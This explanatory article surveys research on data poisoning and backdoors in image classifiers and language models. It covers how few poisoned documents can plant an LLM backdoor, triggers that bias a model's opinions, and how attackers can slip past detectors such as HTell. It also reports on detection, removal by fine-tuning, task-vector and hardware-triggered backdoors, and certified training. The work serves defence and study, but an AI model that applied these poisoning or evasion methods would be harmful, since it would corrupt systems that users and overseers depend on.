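Model hijacking, which gives a model a second, hidden task, relies on poisoned training data. Salem and colleagues assign each label of the hidden task to one of the owner's labels. In a model that sorts faces into eight groups, for example, "group 3" could also stand for a category of the attacker's choice. The attacker submits a disguised image and translates the model's answer back into the hidden task's label. The owner then pays to run the attacker's service and may get the blame if it is illegal. Accuracy was lower on hidden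 tasks harder than recognising digits, at 73.7% for classifying faces and 58.6% for classifying the everyday objects in CIFAR-10. The hidden task also could not have more labels than the owner's, a limit that *CAMH* (2024) later removed. Salem has suggested to CISPA that attackers could use hijacking to mass-produce toxic comments, but these experiments covered only image classifiers.

### How much poison does an attacker need?

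CISPA's papers mostly report the amount of poison as a percentage. The rates range from 0.08% for the image-text encoders to 30% for one of the changing triggers on handwritten digits, with *BadNL* and the composite attack at 3%. The absolute numbers are closer together than the rates. The 0.08% was 125 image-text pairs, and the composite attack's 3% was 480 messages, plus the negative examples.

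Whether a poisoning attack on a large language model succeeds depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it did not.

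For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research on this kind of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plausibly write and publish 250 web pages, but would still have to get them into a company's training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

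One test in the CISPA image-text experiments bears on whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned pairs matters, but it doesn't settle the question. With the rate held at 0.24%, the attack worked about as well on a quarter of COCO as on the whole dataset, although the quarter had only about 355 poisoned pairs instead of 1,420. This could mean that the rate matters, or that 355 pairs were already more than enough. The second explanation is plausible because about 50 pairs in Flickr-PASCAL were enough to bring an aeroplane to sixth place on average.

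Huang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that larger models need more poison. LLaMA-7B reached 100% success at 3% positive examples, while the 13-billion-weight version needed 5% and the 30-billion-weight version 10% for similar results. But their results don't follow this pattern consistently. At 1%, both larger models had higher success rates than the smallest one, and the largest model's success rate was 97% at 3% positive examples, 50% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Such swings make it hard to attribute the differences to size. The composite attack also has to teach a model when not to respond, which is probably harder to learn than producing gibberish after a fixed phrase.

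The amount of poison needed clearly depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, used the composite attack to make Llama-2 speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model rated the answers from 0 (not negative) to 1. The average was 0.12 at a poisoning rate of 5%, no higher than the untouched model's 0.13, and reached only 0.33 when all the training data was poisoned. A different attack, which took its biased examples from GPT-4, scored between 0.25 and 0.51 at 5%. Das and colleagues think the better writing in those examples explains its advantage. If so, no single count or percentage can describe how much poison an attack needs.

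Mathematical proofs show that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model or basic neural network with high probability. The attacker needs to know only rough limits on the input values and something about the training settings. These proofs do not extend to large language models, where even 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

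A backdoor planted during training may also fade before anyone uses the model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally apply before release.

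## Can someone who downloads a model find or remove a backdoor?

Someone who downloads a model usually gets its weights but not its training data. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Februus need clean images, which the user may not have. Data-free detection needs only the model, so a website that hosts thousands of models could in principle check every one. Recent papers report very different results on how well it works.

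### Detection without clean data

The 2026 CISPA study *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* is the first large-scale test of data-free backdoor detectors on pre-trained models, which are trained on general data for others to download and adapt. It covers more than 30,000 models and the common backdoor attacks. Existing detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, despite strong results reported elsewhere. The researchers improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

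They then built a new detector based on convergence speed, which is how quickly an iterative calculation reaches the point where further steps hardly change its result. The new detector outperformed existing ones, and the researchers also used convergence speed to find out why the improved versions of the older methods still missed backdoors. They still consider the problem unsolved.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, report much better results. Their data-free detector, HTell, caught 99.03% of backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. It treats a classifier as two parts: a backbone that turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a head that turns those numbers into a probability for each label. HTell skips the backbone and feeds random numbers straight into the head. For most architectures,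 it then averages the probability of each label:

r_i = (1/N) · Σₙ p_n,i

Here N is the number of random lists, and p_n,i is the probability that the head gives label i for list n. A backdoor tends to make the head assign a wider range of lists to the target label, so random lists get that label more often. In a clean model with ten labels, each label's average probability might be near 0.1. If one label averaged 0.5, HTell would flag the model and identify that label as the likely target. The check takes about 13 milliseconds because it doesn't search for a trigger.

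The main test covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, so the percentages correspond to about 47 missed backdoors and 9 false alarms. But Yu and colleagues describe their clean models as trained from scratch, and the datasets were small standard ones such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a smaller test that was closer to the CISPA study, the team pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and reused them to classify road signs and house numbers. HTell caught 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10 is far smaller than the datasets developers normally use for pre-training. These results therefore don't contradict the CISPA study, and they leave open how well HTell would work on the models people actually download.

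Yu and colleagues' comparison with older detectors supports the CISPA study's doubts. On a shared set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, the data-free method BARBIE flagged 88% of the backdoored models but also 59% of the clean ones. MM-BD, another data-free method, flagged 35% of the backdoored models and 19% of the clean ones.

Although HTell is called "data-free", it also needs example models. The team used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the settings for each architecture, and a new architecture would need its own examples. Even a false alarm rate of 2.11% would be a problem on a large website that hosts models. If 100 of 100,000 hosted models had backdoors, HTell would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean models, so only about one flagged model in 22 would have a backdoor.

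An attacker who knows about HTell can also keep the backdoor out of the head by leaving a clean model's head unchanged. Detection then fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on road signs, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. When the team fed the random numbers into the model one block earlier, detection recovered to 92.1% and 89.3%. They did not test an attacker who also prepares for that change.

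Detectors for language models have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (EMNLP 2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues tested existing detectors on backdoors planted in different ways. Some of these detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, and others learn from example models, as MNTD does. Both kinds had high accuracy on standard benchmarks, but backdoors were significantly harder to detect when the model had been trained on poisoned data either less or more intensively than usual. The attacker chooses this intensity, so a benchmark that uses only one typical setting can overstate how well a detector works.

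### Side effects on unrelated tasks

Adapting a model to a task that the attacker did not expect can also expose a backdoor. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four small language models: BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. In one experiment, they trained BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. At a poisoning rate of 1%, replacing the first word of a review with "Trump" made the model label the review negative 99.96% of the time.

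Acting as an ordinary user, the researchers then replaced the part of the model that chose between "positive" and "negative" with a new final layer. They trained this layer to sort short descriptions into 14 classes, such as companies, films and plants. They left the rest of the model unchanged, as users with limited computing power often do. The new classifier put 6.09% of clean texts in the class "Animal", compared with 99.88% of texts whose first word was "Trump".

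Zhang and colleagues measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

D = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of triggered texts in class x, and Q(x) is the share of clean texts in that class. In the "Animal" case, D is about 2.79, and nearly all of it comes from one class: 0.9988 × ln(0.9988 / 0.0609) ≈ 2.79.

The affected class does not reliably show which label the attacker originally targeted. The researchers also planted backdoors in a model that sorts news by topic and reused that model for the same 14 classes. When the original target label was "Sports", nearly all triggered texts were classified as "Athlete", a related class, but when it was "Sci/Tech", nearly all were classified as "Animal".

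A defender can look for this side effect without knowing the attacker's task. A user could insert many different words into a set of ordinary texts and check whether any of them pushes almost all the texts into one class. Names and brands would be sensible to try first, because an attacker who wants to spread propaganda may choose them as triggers. Zhang and colleagues did not build such a detector, and it would work only if the trigger were among the words tested. The side effect is also sometimes tiny, as on a spam-detection task where the backdoored BART models had divergences of only 0.0015 and 0.0000. The researchers also showed that an attacker can greatly reduce the side effect without knowing the user's task, so a model that shows no distortion may still have a backdoor.

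### Removing a backdoor by further training

A user who cannot find a backdoor might still be able to remove it. Fine-tuning is an obvious method, because many users train a downloaded model further anyway. It removed most of the false links from CISPA's poisoned image-text models. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested it on image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* and reached a hopeful conclusion.

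Sha and colleagues trained the whole model, not just its last layer. Most backdoors in encoders survive if the user trains only a new classifier on top. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model was enough to remove backdoors from encoders, but it did not always work on complete classifiers. For those, they developed "super-fine-tuning", which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The high rates remove the trigger's effect, and the low rates preserve the model's accuracy on clean images. The table gives some of their main results.

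| What the user downloads | Attack | Treatment | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encoder | BadEncoder | Ordinary, 1 pass through the data | 99.8% | 12.7% |
| A classifier to adapt to a new task | BadNets | Ordinary, 100 passes | 94.5% | 22.1% |
| A classifier to adapt to a new task | BadNets | Super-fine-tuning, 3 passes | 94.5% | 9.6% |
| A classifier to use unchanged | Blended, with a faint trigger over the whole image | Super-fine-tuning | 99.7% | 8.2% |

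All these tests had ten labels, so success rates near 10% are about the same as a clean model's. Accuracy on clean inputs after super-fine-tuning was about 94%. But the method requires clean data. For classifiers that the user would otherwise deploy unchanged, Sha and colleagues used a clean version of the original training set, which a user may not be able to get.

Later work is less optimistic about ordinary fine-tuning. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes experiments in which fine-tuning different parts of a network was largely ineffective in every combination. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), most backdoors, with the exception of BadNets, still worked after ordinary fine-tuning with all the available clean data. This is probably because fine-tuning only reduces errors on clean images, and a backdoored model already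 makes few of those, so its weights change very little. The same paper found that moving the weights further from their starting values can weaken a backdoor while preserving clean accuracy. That fits Sha and colleagues' finding about high learning rates, so the later results weaken the claim in their paper's title more than the case for super-fine-tuning.

A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. After Sha and colleagues cleaned a model, an attacker with access to its training could restore the BadNets backdoor in two passes through poisoned data, compared with seven to plant it in a model that had never had a backdoor. This suggests that some trace remained. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, supports this explanation, reporting that the original backdoors still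 existed in models after defences had reduced the attack success rate.

Removing a backdoor can also ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues applied a removal method called RECIPE to a backdoored BERT model that sorted news into four topics. The distortion on other tasks almost disappeared, but accuracy on the original task fell from 92.07% to 26.53%, which is barely better than guessing.

### Backdoors in task vectors

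Some users adapt a model without any training of their own, by adding a task vector to it. To get this set of weight changes, they subtract the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

If fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.62, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.12. A user can add the vector to a model, or subtract it to make the model forget a skill, after multiplying it by a scaling factor of their choice. With a factor of 0.5, addition changes the weight from 0.50 to 0.56, and subtraction changes it to 0.44.

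An attacker who publishes a task vector doesn't know whether the user will add it to a model's weights or subtract it. An ordinary backdoor survives addition, which moves the weights towards those of the backdoored model, but not subtraction, which moves them in the opposite direction. Hsu and colleagues first tried to train one backdoor for both operations, but the training errors did not fall. They then trained a separate vector for each operation and averaged the two, but the backdoor did not work in the averaged vector.

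Their attack, BadTV, instead combines two different backdoors in one vector, so that one works after addition and the other after subtraction. The two must interfere with each other as little as possible, and the attack must work for a range of scaling factors. In tests on CLIP image classifiers with no other task vectors added, nearly all success rates were above 98%. The main exception was an attack called Narcissus on handwritten digits, at about 10%. Hsu and colleagues report that existing defences, including two designed for this kind of attack, failed against BadTV, mainly because they severely reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

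A user who has added a bad vector can restore the previous weights exactly by subtracting the same vector with the same scaling factor. BadTV's second backdoor threatens someone who subtracts the vector from a model that never contained it, for example to remove an unwanted skill.

### When the hardware is the trigger

Even a correct test result may apply only to the machine that ran the test. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so rounding produces slightly different totals. A calculation whose exact answer is 1 gave 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a study with one CISPA co-author, shows that image classifiers can be altered so that this tiny difference changes the label of a chosen picture. The reported success rate was above 94% for every pair of devices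 except one pair that gave identical results on one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. A user could therefore test the exact picture on a development machine, see the right answer and get the wrong one in production. The attack affects only pictures chosen in advance and becomes ineffective with more than about four of them. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data also reduced the success rate to 6% or less on all three models.

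### What certified training can guarantee

All the defences so far rely on experiments, and a new attack may get past them. Certified training instead gives a mathematical proof that a limited change to the training data could not have changed a particular prediction. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, developed a method that covers changes to both the training data and the input at prediction time. For an input x with the correct label y, it tries to prove:

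f_θ(x′) = y for every θ in Θ and every x′ in S

S contains every version of the input in which each value differs from the original by at most a small amount, ε′. Θ contains all the weights that training could produce if an attacker changed each value in the training data by at most ε. These sets are infinite, so FullCert cannot test their members one by one. It replaces each number with an interval and follows the intervals through training and prediction. FullCert certifies the prediction if every possible output has the correct label.

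The intervals widen as training continues. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next adjustment subtracts between 0.1 and 0.3, the new weight lies between 0.1 and 0.5, an interval twice as wide. After many steps, the intervals may include weights that no real attack could produce. FullCert may then fail to certify a safe prediction, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a backdoor.

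One small experiment used points on a plane that form two interlocking half-moons, with ε and ε′ both set to 0.001. The other, also small, used only the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with both set to 0.0001. Without pre-training, FullCert certified correct predictions for 75% of test points and 60% of test digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0001 is about one-fortieth of the step between neighbouring shades of grey. A white square in the corner of a picture and a false label are both far outside this limit, so the guarantee does not cover attacks like *BadNets*. Lorenz and colleagues say that the method suits small-scale settings and that larger models remain a problem for certification in general.

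The FullCert paper compares its method with BagFlip, which covers a different kind of change, namely flipped features or labels in a small percentage of the data. That is closer to ordinary poisoning, but BagFlip has to train 1,000 models for one task, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Certification has to track the training run from the start, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot compute a certificate from the weights alone. A certificate from the supplier is useful only if the user can trust or repeat the supplier's training.

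*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) addresses the widening intervals by calculating exact limits for each training step. In a small worked example, FullCert's limits for one output are −4 and 2, while *MIBP-Cert*'s are −4 and 0. The researchers report more stable training and higher certified accuracy for larger changes to the data. The method needs much more computation because it solves two optimisation problems for every weight at every training step, which would be 14 billion problems per step for a language model with 7 billion weights.
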